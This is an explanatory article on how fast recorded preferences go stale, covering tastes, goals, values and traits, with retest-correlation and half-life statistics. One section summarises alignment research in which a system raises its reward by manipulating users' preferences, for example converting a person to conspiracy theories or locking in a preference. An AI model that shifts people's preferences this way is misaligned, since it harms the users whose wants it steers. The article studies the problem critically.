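# How long a fixed record of a person's preferences stays accurate, by domain

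## What is a frozen preference snapshot, and when is it stale?

A preference snapshot is a record of what a person wants at one moment, which a system then treats as a fixed target. AI systems that learn from human feedback, and assistants that act on a user's behalf, depend on some form of these records. A snapshot can become stale because it stays the same while the person changes. How long it stays accurate probably depends on what it records, since a liking for hot food, a savings plan and a political opinion may change at different speeds. Psychologists and survey researchers have asked the same people the same questions over years and sometimes decades, and their results allow rough estimates of those speeds.

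In an invented example, Nadia, thirty-one, sets up a personal assistant in a two-hour conversation with a voice interviewer. She likes very hot food. She is saving for a flat in the city centre because she expects rents to keep rising. She opposes a new airport runway, puts independence above security, and comes across as outgoing. The assistant gets access to her calendar, messages and monthly budget. Three years later it still books Sichuan restaurants, moves money into the flat fund and fills her Friday evenings. By then Nadia has a daughter and a job forty kilometres away. She no longer wants the flat, and she would trade a fair amount of independence for a steady income. The assistant is working correctly, since it is doing what she originally asked for.

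The interview, at least, is realistic. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults. They then had a language model use the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, the model matched 69.4% of a person's answers from the interview alone, and 72.8% when it also had that person's answers to other survey questions. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own first answers. A long interview therefore captures a good deal about a person, but people's answers vary somewhat even within two weeks. The retest doesn't show how much they would change over three years.

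Assistants that do update their memory can still act on old preferences. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark that draws on a million real user engagement events, tests whether a system keeps using a short-lived preference after it has lapsed. The best performer, GPT-5.5 with a text-based memory, still used the outdated stance 25.7% of the time. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a participant whose role-play story had advanced by about two years. The character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to describing a poor student. These errors matter more once an assistant sends messages and manages schedules on its own. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) warns that over months of use, a missed change can produce systematic errors across interactions.

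### Why hold a system to someone's first answers?

A system that is judged by whether Nadia is satisfied can also succeed by changing what satisfies her. This is a problem with following whatever she wants now, even though her case seems to support doing so.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI system that acts over time. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, the world moves to $s_{t+1}$, and a reward function $R$ scores the step. Ordinarily $R$ never changes. In the paper's version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function is indexed by the person's state of mind $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. $\theta$ can change from step to step, and the system's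 own actions may contribute to the change. The same restaurant booking can then score well under Nadia's preferences at thirty-one and badly under her preferences at thirty-four, and the designer has to decide which score to use.

Write $R_{\theta}(t)$ for the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would give to step $t$. Two of the possible answers, over $H$ steps numbered from 0, are:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_1}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(H-1)$$

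$$U_{\text{initial}} = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_0}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(H-1)$$

The real-time objective scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. The initial-reward objective, which expresses the preference snapshot as a formula, scores every step by the person's preferences at the start, $\theta_0$.

An example shows the appeal of a snapshot. A system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100 points. But it turns him into a believer, and he then gives each further exposure 100 points. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises real-time reward converts Bob and keeps him converted. The initial-reward objective ignores the points Bob gives as a believer, so the best policy is to leave him alone. The designer's intuition is that a system has nothing to gain by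 changing what a person wants if it ignores every later change.

Carroll and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong. Suppose the designer takes the snapshot when Bob is already a believer. If he later drifts out of his beliefs for reasons of his own, the best policy under the snapshot is to push him back into them. They call this reward lock-in. Periodically renewing the reward model may not fix it, because a locked-in Bob will restate the locked-in preference. Serving a snapshot can also change a person's preferences away from the ones it recorded. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition steers him into poetry and keeps him there, though each step is worth −10 points by his new preferences. In their model, this loss has no upper limit.

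These toy examples show only that such failures can happen. When an assistant uses a snapshot for a few years, the most common problem may simply be that the person changes for ordinary reasons and the assistant does not adapt. In another example from the same paper, a designer fits a therapy chatbot to the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at the time endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later.

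How much that matters depends on how fast $\theta$ changes without AI influence. Carroll and colleagues call the path it would take the natural reward evolution, and one of the eight objectives they compare scores each step by the preferences the person would have had along that path. (Each of the eight either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy.) Carroll and colleagues assume the path is known. Long-running panel surveys come close to measuring it, because most of their answers date from before AI assistants existed.

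A snapshot is stale when it no longer matches the person, but whether an assistant should still follow it is a separate, moral question. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She had meant her first request to hold even after she stopped agreeing with it.

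The reason a person's preferences changed also matters. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that most alignment methods treat preferences as static, which they consider reasonable over fairly short timescales. Over longer periods, they write, preferences can change through adaptation to what is available, drift, learning, reflection or deliberate choice, such as taking up an art form in order to appreciate it better. If someone has only learned something new, an assistant might in principle work out what the better-informed person would want. If the person's values have changed, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so this method gives no answer. In their view, a good assistant leaves room for a person's values to grow without manipulating or restricting them. Survey correlations show that answers changed but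 not which of these causes was responsible.

### What is in the snapshot

Nadia's interview contains one item from each of five domains. Her liking for hot food is a taste, meaning she enjoys it for its own sake. The flat is an instrumental goal, something she wants as a means to an end, in this case protection from rising rents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such goals depend on beliefs, so if Nadia comes to expect falling rents, she may suddenly stop wanting the flat even though the desires behind that goal haven't changed. Her opposition to the runway is an attitude, a judgement for or against a particular object or issue.

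Preferring independence to security is a matter of values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) defines values as abstract ideals that serve as guiding principles in life, and states that, unlike attitudes or needs, they do not easily change with circumstances. This stability is a theoretical prediction that panel data can test.

Being outgoing is a personality trait, a fairly lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. A trait is better understood as evidence about preferences than as a preference. *Are Some People More Consistent?* (Wright and Jackson, 2022) used data from a German panel whose trait questionnaire includes the item "I tend to be lazy". Someone who agrees with that has described a habit, which they may strongly want to change. An assistant that read the answer as an instruction could do the opposite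 of what the person wants. There is also some evidence that values and traits behave differently over time. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the values people rated as more important tended to stay more stable. Traits, which it tracked in 2,424 of the same people, were about equally stable whether they were strong or weak. This is roughly what one would expect if people hold on to what they care about but don't hold on to their habits in the same way.

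Passing moods don't belong in any of these domains. One companion user in *Before Bringing It Up* wished the AI had not kept a temporary mood at all, but thought that if it had to, "one week is enough."

### What it means to stay the same

Researchers use "stable" in several senses, and a personal assistant needs a different sense from the one they usually report. W. W. Norton's textbook *Personality Development* gives the example of three children who score 20, 40 and 60 on agreeableness, then 40, 60 and 80 as young adults. The correlation between the two sets of scores is a perfect 1.0, although each person's score has risen by 20 points.

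The gap gets wider when a person has several priorities. In the invented table below, three people rate three priorities from 0 to 10, then rate them again three years later.

| | Career | Time with family | Travel | Correlation between the person's own two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 → 6 | 3 → 8 | 6 → 7 | −1.0 |
| Ben | 7 → 4 | 5 → 9 | 4 → 5 | −0.5 |
| Chloe | 4 → 2 | 8 → 10 | 5 → 6 | +1.0 |
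| Group average | 6.7 → 4.0 | 5.3 → 9.0 | 5.0 → 6.0 | |
| Correlation between the group's two rankings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |

In each column, everyone keeps the same rank, so rank-order stability is perfect for all three priorities. Ana, for example, cared about her career more than Ben or Chloe did at the start, and she still does. The group averages moved a good deal, which is mean-level change. Each person's own scores also moved, by different amounts, which is individual change. The rows show profile stability, the extent to which one person keeps the same order of priorities. Chloe kept hers, but Ana's reversed, with career going from first to last and family from last to first.

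*Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rank-order stability, which is whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, from profile stability, which is whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. An assistant that has to choose between a late meeting and dinner at home for Ana depends on profile stability, and whether she is more ambitious than Ben is irrelevant. The assistant also needs to know about individual change, since the size of a shift matters when it decides how much money or time to commit. *Personality Stability* (2017), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, adds continuity of the construct itself, because comparisons over time mean little if a question no longer measures the same thing.

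Most of the literature reports rank-order stability. According to Wright and Jackson, researchers typically use it to show that personality is consistent, while profile stability is "less examined". Researchers have practical reasons for this, since a correlation across a sample is easy to compute for a single trait and to pool across studies.

Leijen and colleagues measured nine values in 1,599 Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020. The rank-order correlation across the twelve years, averaged over the nine values, was .44, while the average correlation between a person's own two value rankings was .61. The second figure partly reflects how much people resemble one another, so the gap doesn't establish that profiles are more stable. Most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so one person's 2008 ranking would correlate somewhat with a stranger's 2020 ranking. Wright and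 Jackson checked for this in four panels with 21,616 members by pairing the trait profiles of randomly chosen strangers. The expected correlation between strangers was above zero, but two profiles from the same person correlated considerably more strongly. These correlations were somewhat smaller when they subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only what was distinctive about each person.

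Individuals also vary widely around these averages. In the Dutch panel, a quarter of people had a profile correlation below .47 and another quarter had one above .84, with extremes of −.97 and 1.00. Wright and Jackson found average trait-profile correlations between .58 and .69 at the start of their four panels, with individuals ranging from −1 to +1. Some real people are therefore like Ana. A rank-order figure for a whole population is a rough guide to how fast a domain changes, and often the only one available, but it doesn't show whether a particular user is like her.

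### The staleness horizon

A snapshot gradually loses agreement with the person's preferences, so we can say how long it lasts only after the designer chooses a minimum acceptable level of agreement, $c$. If $A(t)$ is the agreement between the snapshot and the person's preferences after time $t$, the staleness horizon is the first $t$ at which $A(t) < c$.

The horizon depends heavily on the required level of agreement, $c$. In the data from Park and colleagues, people matched their own survey answers only 79.5% of the time after two weeks, so a designer who requires 80% agreement has a horizon of two weeks at most. (Some of that shortfall is random error in answering rather than a change of mind.) Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, so a snapshot whose accuracy has fallen that far is no better than a guess made without knowing the person. A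 sensible $c$ for these questions lies between the two figures. At 70%, the horizon would be longer than two weeks, but the study doesn't show how much longer.

A horizon is only meaningful when reported with its measure as well as its level, because a correlation of .7 and an agreement of 70% are different standards. On the survey questions with graded answers, the same people had a retest correlation of .76 over the same two weeks.

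The same level doesn't suit everything in the record either. Nadia could lose three years of savings to a wrong guess about the flat, but only an evening to a wrong guess about dinner. A snapshot that is right about nine in ten of her preferences is still a bad one if it is wrong about the flat.

The assistant will also usually find out about a change late. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated users, separates the moment a preference changes from the moment the user first expresses the change, because real conversations seldom reveal when or why it happened. Nadia may have stopped wanting the flat months before she said anything that would let an assistant notice, and the snapshot would have been stale that whole time.

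## How does a retest correlation become a half-life?

A staleness horizon depends on the whole curve of agreement over time, but most studies measure only one or two points on it. Researchers might ask the same people the same questions five years apart and find that the two sets of scores correlate at .62. Converting that correlation into a half-life requires assuming a shape for the rest of the curve. Three shapes are common, and for the same data they can give a half-life of seven years, a half-life of fourteen years, or no half-life at all.

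An invented panel shows why, because we can set its true values in advance. Several thousand adults fill in a questionnaire about how adventurous they are with food, then fill it in again five years later. Real differences between people account for 80% of the variance in scores and random error accounts for the rest, so the reliability is .80. Of the variance from real differences, 60% never fades, and this is the stable share. The other 40% comes from influences that can change, and this part correlates with itself at .85 after one year, .85² = .72 after two years, and so on. The researchers don't know any of these values and see only the five-year correlation of .62.

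### Plain decay

The simplest assumption is that the correlation loses the same proportion of its value every year. If it stands at $r$ after $t$ years, the half-life of the correlation is

$$h = t \times \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}$$

For the panel, this gives 5 × (−0.693) / (−0.475) = 7.3 years.

This half-life depends on when the researchers retested people, which it shouldn't. After two weeks, they would have found a correlation of about .80, below 1 almost entirely because of random error, and the formula would have given a half-life of six weeks. After twenty years, they would have found a correlation of .49, and the formula would have given a half-life of nearly twenty years.

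*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a study of how well language models can stand in for individual people, reports a pooled retest correlation of .612 for 2,058 people who answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. If the correlation started at 1 and decayed exponentially, its half-life would be less than six weeks. The paper instead treats .612 as the share of stable signal in the answers, which is more sensible because few people change their opinions that much in a month.

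### Dividing out the error

Random error lowers a retest correlation by the same factor however long the gap is. The observed correlation is the latent correlation multiplied by the reliability, so dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives the latent one. For the panel, .62 / .80 = .78, and putting .78 into the half-life formula gives 13.8 years.

The psychologist James Conley used this form of decay in 1984 to summarise 60 long-running studies. As Asendorpf (1992), in *Beyond stability*, sets it out, Conley's formula is

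$$C = R \times s^n$$

where $C$ is the observed correlation after $n$ years, $R$ is the questionnaire's internal consistency (how well its questions agree with one another on a single occasion) and $s$ is the latent correlation over one year. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, $R$ = .90 and $s$ = .98 predict correlations of .61 after 19 years and .36 after 45. The observed figures were .62 and .33. Conley's yearly figure for self-opinion, mainly life satisfaction, was .93. In half-lives of the latent correlation, .98 a year is 34 years and .93 a year is under ten, so small differences in a yearly figure matter a great deal.

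People seem to find this compounding hard to judge. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a blog post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, describes a Twitter poll about the one-year stability of personality. Only 11% of respondents chose above .9, which Schimmack considers right, while 43% thought it was .7 at most. But at .7 a year, a trait's correlation with itself would fall to .03 after ten years.

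A researcher who doesn't know a measure's reliability can sometimes work it out from retest correlations over two intervals. In data that Replication Index takes from an old study of values, scores for religious values correlated at .75 after one year and .60 after twenty. If the latent correlation is multiplied by a constant $s$ each year, then .75 = reliability × $s$ and .60 = reliability × $s^{20}$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $s^{19}$ = .80, so $s$ is .988 and the reliability is .76. The latent correlation then has a half-life of 59 years. Without the correction for reliability, the half-life would be 2.4 years based on the one-year correlation and 27 years based on the twenty-year correlation.

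For the invented panel, though, dividing out the error doesn't fully solve the problem:

| Interval | Observed correlation | Half-life, plain decay | Latent correlation | Half-life, error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | .80 | 6 weeks | .998 | 10.7 years |
| 1 year | .75 | 2.4 years | .94 | 11.2 years |
| 5 years | .62 | 7.3 years | .78 | 13.8 years |
| 10 years | .54 | 11.4 years | .68 | 17.9 years |
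| 20 years | .49 | 19.6 years | .62 | 28.6 years |

The values in the last column vary much less than the plain half-lives, but they still grow with the interval. The latent correlation falls quickly at first and then hardly at all, so no single decay rate fits it.

### A part that never fades

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, introduced a formula that allows for this, the Meta-Analytic Stability and Change model, or MASC. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, give it in full. With $k$ for the yearly carry-over of the changing part, it is

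$$r(t) = \text{rel} \times \left(\text{change} \times (k^t - 1) + 1\right)$$

Here rel is the reliability and change is the share of the real differences that can fade, so the stable share is 1 − change. The expression in the outer brackets is the latent correlation. For the panel it works out as

$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.85^t$$

After five years, .85⁵ is .44, so the latent correlation is .60 + .18 = .78, and multiplying by .80 gives the observed .62.

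The latent correlation therefore has no half-life, because it levels off at .60 and never falls to .50. The changing part does have one, ln 0.5 / ln 0.85 = 4.3 years. The same panel now has three correctly calculated half-lives, 7.3, 13.8 and 4.3 years, so a reported half-life is hard to interpret unless the study says which quantity it describes.

For an assistant, the time at which agreement drops below a required level $c$ is more useful than a half-life. Setting the latent correlation equal to $c$ and solving for $t$ gives

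$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{c - (1 - \text{change})}{\text{change}}\right)}{\ln k}$$

If the required level is .8, the fraction is (.8 − .6) / .4 = .5, so the horizon is one half-life of the changing part, 4.3 years. At .7 the fraction is .25 and the horizon is 8.5 years. At .9 the horizon is 1.8 years. At .6 or below there is no horizon, because the latent correlation never falls below .6.

Error-corrected decay, fitted to the same five-year figure, reaches a level of .8 after 4.4 years and .7 after 7.1 years. The two shapes differ greatly only at lower levels and longer times. Replication Index likewise reports that, on real data, models with and without a stable share give similar results for periods under ten years and differ mainly over long intervals, where there are few studies. For an assistant with a three-year-old snapshot, estimating reliability accurately probably matters more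 than choosing between these two shapes.

A level of .8 has some precedent. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, treat a retest correlation of .80 as the minimum for diagnostic decisions about individuals, and find that adults' scores on ability tests meet it for more than five years. Their standard applies to the observed correlation, so the food questionnaire, with a reliability of .80, would drop below it almost at once, even though the latent correlation stays above .8 for 4.3 years.

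The latent correlation also overstates how accurate a real snapshot stays, because it compares people's true preferences at two times, while the assistant has only an imperfect record of the earlier ones. Reliability is the square of the correlation between a measured score and the true one (Long, 2025, *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*), so the panel's records, with a reliability of .80, correlate at √.80 = .89 with people's true preferences on the day of the interview. Multiplying the latent correlation by .89 gives the record's correlation with their later preferences. That correlation falls below .8 after 1.9 years instead of 4.3, and below .7 after 4.8 years instead of 8.5. A longer or better interview would bring these times closer to 4.3 and 8.5 years, even if people's preferences were no more stable.

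Part of personality may never fade. Anusic and Schimmack attributed 83% of the reliable differences in personality traits to stable influences. In one study that Replication Index discusses, personality had an average latent correlation of .68 from the start of college to the end, and .62 from then to age 40. If all change accumulated, the correlation over the whole period would be .68 × .62 = .42, but it was .55. There are also theoretical reasons to expect something like this. The formal model in *Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005) combines random events, the interplay of people with their surroundings, and "developmental constancies", which are influences that stay the same as a person develops.

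The size of the stable share is less certain. For the oldest age group, MASC estimated it at about 80% and predicted the same correlation over twenty years as over ten, because the curve levelled off so early. An earlier post on Replication Index tested this prediction against a US panel with three waves about ten years apart. For all five major personality traits, the twenty-year correlation was lower than both ten-year correlations. For neuroticism, it was .72, compared with .78 and .80. Schimmack, who had helped create MASC, concluded that it overestimated the stable share.

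### How many measurements does it take?

Two measurements give one correlation, but MASC has three unknowns: the reliability, the changing share and the speed of change. Quite different populations can therefore produce the panel's correlation of .62.

| What is happening | Reliability | Changing share | Yearly carry-over | Latent correlation after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes, and the questionnaire is poor | .62 | 0 | – | 1.00 |
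| The questionnaire is perfect, and everything fades | 1.00 | 1.00 | .91 | .15 |
| There is some error, and everything fades | .80 | 1.00 | .95 | .37 |
| The invented panel | .80 | .40 | .85 | .62 |

More people wouldn't help. A panel of a million would estimate the .62 very precisely and still fit every row.

A third measurement helps if the researcher is willing to assume that there is no stable share. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise pointed out that change accumulates while random error doesn't. If true scores at each wave depend only on those at the wave before, the latent correlation from wave 1 to wave 3 is the product of the two shorter ones. Random error reduces each observed correlation by the same factor, so the product of the two shorter correlations contains the reliability twice and the long one contains it once. Dividing leaves the reliability:

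$$\text{rel} = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

In Long's example, correlations of .65, .65 and .60 give a reliability of .70 and a latent correlation of .92 between neighbouring waves. If the true reliability were .90, the latent correlation would be only .72. Underestimating reliability always leads to overestimating stability, because variation attributed to error can't also be attributed to change.

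In the invented panel, the correlation is .62 over each five-year interval and .54 over the full ten years. Heise's formula gives a reliability of .71 when it is really .80, and a five-year latent correlation of .87 when it is really .78. The estimate of .87 implies a half-life of about 25 years. These errors arise because the formula treats some of the real change, the part that fades early, as random error. Levin (1993), in *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies*, showed that Conley's curve is equivalent to a model of Heise's kind when reliability and the process of change are constant over time, so a curve like Conley's fitted to these figures would have the same problem. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* adds that minor departures from the assumed process of change can greatly bias reliability estimates, which can also vary widely from sample to sample.

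Four equally spaced waves are enough in principle to estimate the yearly carry-over of the changing part, its share and the reliability. The panel's correlations after five, ten and fifteen years are .622, .543 and .508, so the correlation falls by .079 and then by .035. Reliability and the stable share affect the size of these drops but not their ratio, which is .44. This ratio is the five-year carry-over of the changing part, and its fifth root is the yearly carry-over, .85. The changing share and the reliability can then be calculated from the correlations themselves.

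But this works only if the correlations are very accurate. If the fifteen-year correlation had been .52 instead of .508, the calculated half-life of the changing part would be 2.8 years, and if it had been .50, the half-life would be 5.7 years. In a panel of 1,000 people, the sampling error of one correlation of this size is about .02, which is larger than either difference.

Usami (2026), in *Matrix Decomposition-Based Approach to Estimate the STARTS Model*, tested how often this kind of estimation fails. Like MASC, the STARTS model divides scores into a stable trait, a changing part and error. Usami generated data from the model itself, so that its assumptions were true, then fitted the model to them with maximum likelihood, the standard method. With four waves and 200 people, between 56% and 70% of runs gave an improper result, meaning at least one variance was negative or practically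 zero. With eight waves and 1,000 people, between 6% and 24% did. Usami's own method avoided improper results by that definition, but it still often gave variances close to zero. Bayesian methods also avoid them by starting from assumptions about plausible values, but if those assumptions are badly wrong, the estimates can be too.

A meta-analysis covers many retest intervals by combining studies instead of following one group for decades. Bagaïni and colleagues assembled 74,264 retest correlations for measures of people's willingness to take risks, over intervals of up to twenty years, and averaged them into 8,465 before fitting MASC. One problem is that studies with long intervals may differ from those with short ones in other ways. In their data, the panel a correlation came from explained 18.8% of the variation, while the length of the interval explained only 6.8%. The model allows for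 differences in reliability between samples, which addresses part of this problem.

Adding more waves doesn't solve the problem of errors that repeat. Some people tend to agree with statements whatever the content. In the three-wave US panel on Replication Index, this habit correlated .53 over each ten-year interval and .54 over twenty years, so it didn't fade over the longer gap. A questionnaire that picks up such a habit will overstate the stable share of the preference it is meant to measure. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) states that once errors may persist, the data can't separate stability in the thing measured from stability in the error, so the researcher has to assume a limit on how persistent the errors are. Conley commented under the Replication Index post that giving people the same questionnaire repeatedly probably made their personalities look too stable, and that he had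 intended his model for comparable but not identical measures.

### Correlations as odds

A correlation of .78 is hard to picture. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, describe a translation that the psychologist William Dunlap published in 1994. Pick two people at random, and note which of them scored higher the first time. The probability that the same person scores higher the second time is

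$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. A table in East Carolina University's *CL*, a statistics handout, gives 86% for a correlation of .90, 80% for .80, 75% for .70, 70% for .60 and 67% for .50. Pure chance gives 50%. So when a correlation has fallen from 1 to .5, two pairs in three are still in their original order. In the invented panel, 78% of pairs keep their true order over five years, and the figure never falls below 70%.

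Liu and colleagues show that, for positive correlations, the same percentage is the chance that someone above average the first time is above average the second time. More demanding predictions are less likely to be right. In one of their examples, two aptitude tests correlate at .767. People who score above 22 on the first, somewhat better than average, have an 83% chance of being in the top half on the second but only a 43% chance of being in the top fifth.

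All these percentages assume that the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, roughly a bell curve in two dimensions. If the latent correlation of .78 arose instead because 22% of people swapped their old taste for a random new one while everyone else stayed the same, 86% of pairs of people would keep their order, rather than 78%.

### What a half-life leaves out

A half-life calculated from rank-order correlations misses any change that is the same for everyone. If everyone in the food panel became two points more cautious, every horizon would stay the same, but every snapshot would be off by two points. A designer would have to track the average separately and adjust for it. The half-life also misses changes in the order of a person's own priorities. For career in Ana's group, it would be infinite even though her own ranking reversed.

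The correlation also doesn't show whether people changed gradually or suddenly. Asendorpf illustrates this with two invented samples of six people that have the same averages, spread of scores and correlation (.49). In one, four people change by the same amount and the other two differ sharply from them. In the other, all six differ somewhat from the average change.

An assistant should read the panel's half-life of 4.3 years as compatible with either gradual or sudden change. The changing part of people's taste might drift a little every year in everyone, or it might be completely replaced each year in a random 15% of people, perhaps after an illness or a move abroad, and stay the same in the rest. Both processes give correlations for the changing part of .85 after one year, .72 after two and .50 after 4.3. By then, gradual drift would have made nearly every record somewhat wrong. Sudden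 change would have left half the people with exactly the tastes they started with and completely replaced the changing part in the other half.

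## How long do tastes and everyday preferences last?

Researchers have seldom followed people's tastes for long. Most studies that asked the same people twice how much they liked a food, a face or a painting waited a few weeks between the two, which is long enough to show how noisy the answers are but usually too short to show real change. The studies that ran for years mostly followed children and teenagers. Few therefore cover a case like Nadia's, an adult whose assistant has relied on her liking for hot food for three years.

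### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

The human study released with *HorizonBench* covers the kind of preference an assistant needs to know. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, each time rating 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. There are four preferences in each of 13 categories. Six categories are concrete (food, activities, social settings, daily rhythms, media and environment) and seven are value-based (work style, achievement, planning, risk and novelty, communication, learning, and values). The concrete questions are about features such as spiciness, crowding or time of day, so people can answer them regardless of what they buy.

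In each survey, participants also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those too. Two weeks later they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again. The surveys collected 83,024 ratings, along with participants' forecasts of their own later answers.

The main analysis uses 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. An event counts as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. By that rule, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved shifted by an average of 3.64 points. The benchmark's simulated users change preferences at about this rate, and all 25 AI models in the main test chose those users' outdated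 preferences too often.

The figure depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of one point, 69.6% of events qualify, with two points 45.7%, and with four points 6.6%. (The one-point figure is probably too low as a count of events followed by some movement, because the rule leaves out events after which all six ratings moved.)

A bigger problem is that ratings also move when nothing has happened. Suppose nobody's preferences changed at all, but each rating had a 13% chance of landing three or more points from the previous one because the person was unsure or careless. The chance that at least two of six ratings would move that far is

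$$1 - 0.87^6 - 6 \times 0.13 \times 0.87^5 = 0.178$$

So random error alone could produce a figure of 17.8%, slightly more than the study found. But the large moves in the study were more bunched than independent errors would be, with an average of 2.6 per qualifying event instead of 2.2. Some events may really have shifted several preferences together. Careless participants would cause the same bunching, since someone who fills in a survey at random changes many ratings at once.

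The released data could settle much of this. Some planned events fell through or came late, and participants still rated the linked preferences again. If those ratings changed about as often as ratings linked to events that happened on time, the events explain little of the change. Participants also kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events, so a researcher could check whether a rating that jumped stayed at its new level, as it should after a lasting change of taste, or went back. The paper reports neither comparison. It also gives no retest correlations for the 13 categories and doesn't compare concrete preferences with value-based ones, although it lists that comparison as a possible use of the data. The published results therefore can't show whether a liking for spicy food lasts longer than a liking for risk.

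The sample was also unusual. About 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, 80% were single, and nearly all were under forty.

### Asking again about the same picture

People's rankings of pictures can shift over two weeks even when nothing in particular has happened. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank four sets of eight pictures (paintings and photographs of landscapes and faces) from least to most favourite, then rank them again two weeks later. Random ranking would move each picture by an average of 2.63 places. Undergraduates were the most consistent group and moved each picture by 1.07 places on average, compared with 1.21 for adults over thirty, 1.69 for the oldest group and 2.06 for children aged three to six. Each group had only 9 to 16 people, so the differences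 between ages are rough estimates.

The undergraduates' taste in landscapes probably did not change much in two weeks. More likely, they liked several of the eight pictures about equally but had to rank them anyway, so those pictures changed places between rankings. An assistant that learned only the first ranking would treat the order of those pictures as a firm preference.

When people give the same answers twice, some of that consistency seems to come from real liking rather than memory of their first answers. In *I know what I like*, Halpern, Ly and colleagues tested people with Alzheimer's disease, who had no explicit memory of the paintings they had judged two weeks earlier. Their preferences were about as stable as those of people the same age without the disease.

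Ratings of films and other products are also inconsistent. In a controlled experiment, Jasberg and Sizov (2017, *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*) found that people gave different ratings to the same items when asked repeatedly. They argue for treating a rating as a spread of probable scores instead of a single number. If someone wavers between three stars and four, no single prediction can match every answer, and a difference between recommender systems that is smaller than this variation may mean little.

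The order in which people see things biases their ratings. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, describes how Potter, a contestant in Netflix's public competition to predict film ratings, looked for this anchoring effect. Someone who has just watched three four-star films may give *Blade Runner* five stars, but after a week of bad films may give it four or even three. Potter found the effect in the Netflix data, and correcting for it gave a better estimate of people's underlying tastes. Without the correction, a run of generous ratings could look like a change in taste.

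### A song, a genre or a style

A taste appears much more stable when the question defines it broadly. *From death metal to R&B?* (2010) surveyed 236 Dutch adolescents and young adults three times over 21 months, asking them to name their three favourite artists and rate a range of genres. The researchers combined the genres into five styles: pop, urban, elite, rock and dance. Favourite artists changed quickly. For genres and styles, the study measured profile stability, which is how consistent each person's pattern of ratings stayed over time. Genre ratings were moderately consistent, with correlations between .41 and .67, and style ratings were very consistent, with correlations between .77 and .86.

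If those correlations covered the full 21 months and decayed at a constant rate from 1, genre preferences would have a half-life of 1.4 to 3 years and style preferences a half-life of 4.6 to 8 years. Both estimates come from the same people over the same period and differ only in how detailed the preference categories are.

In food studies, scores that combine many foods were also more consistent on retest than ratings of single foods, though the studies tested different people. In *Assessing Food Liking*, which tested Australian and Thai participants, questionnaire ratings of single foods mostly had retest figures between .40 and .59, although broccoli's was .75 or higher. *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population* combined 12 savoury foods into one score and 20 sweet foods into another. Among 139 people who answered twice, about six weeks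 apart, both scores had retest figures between .75 and .90.

Part of this gap has nothing to do with how long tastes last. Suppose that 30% of the variance in ratings of one savoury food comes from how much people like savoury food in general, 20% from how much they like that particular food, and 50% from random error. If nobody's tastes change, two ratings of the same food will correlate at .50. Averaging twelve such foods keeps all of the general liking but divides the other two parts by twelve, so the two averages correlate at

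$$\frac{0.30 + 0.20/12}{0.30 + 0.20/12 + 0.50/12} = 0.88$$

The same averaging probably explains some of the difference between music genres and styles. Small changes in how much someone likes different artists can also push one out of their top three. And if most young people prefer pop to elite music such as classical, that shared ranking will inflate the correlations for styles, as it does for values.

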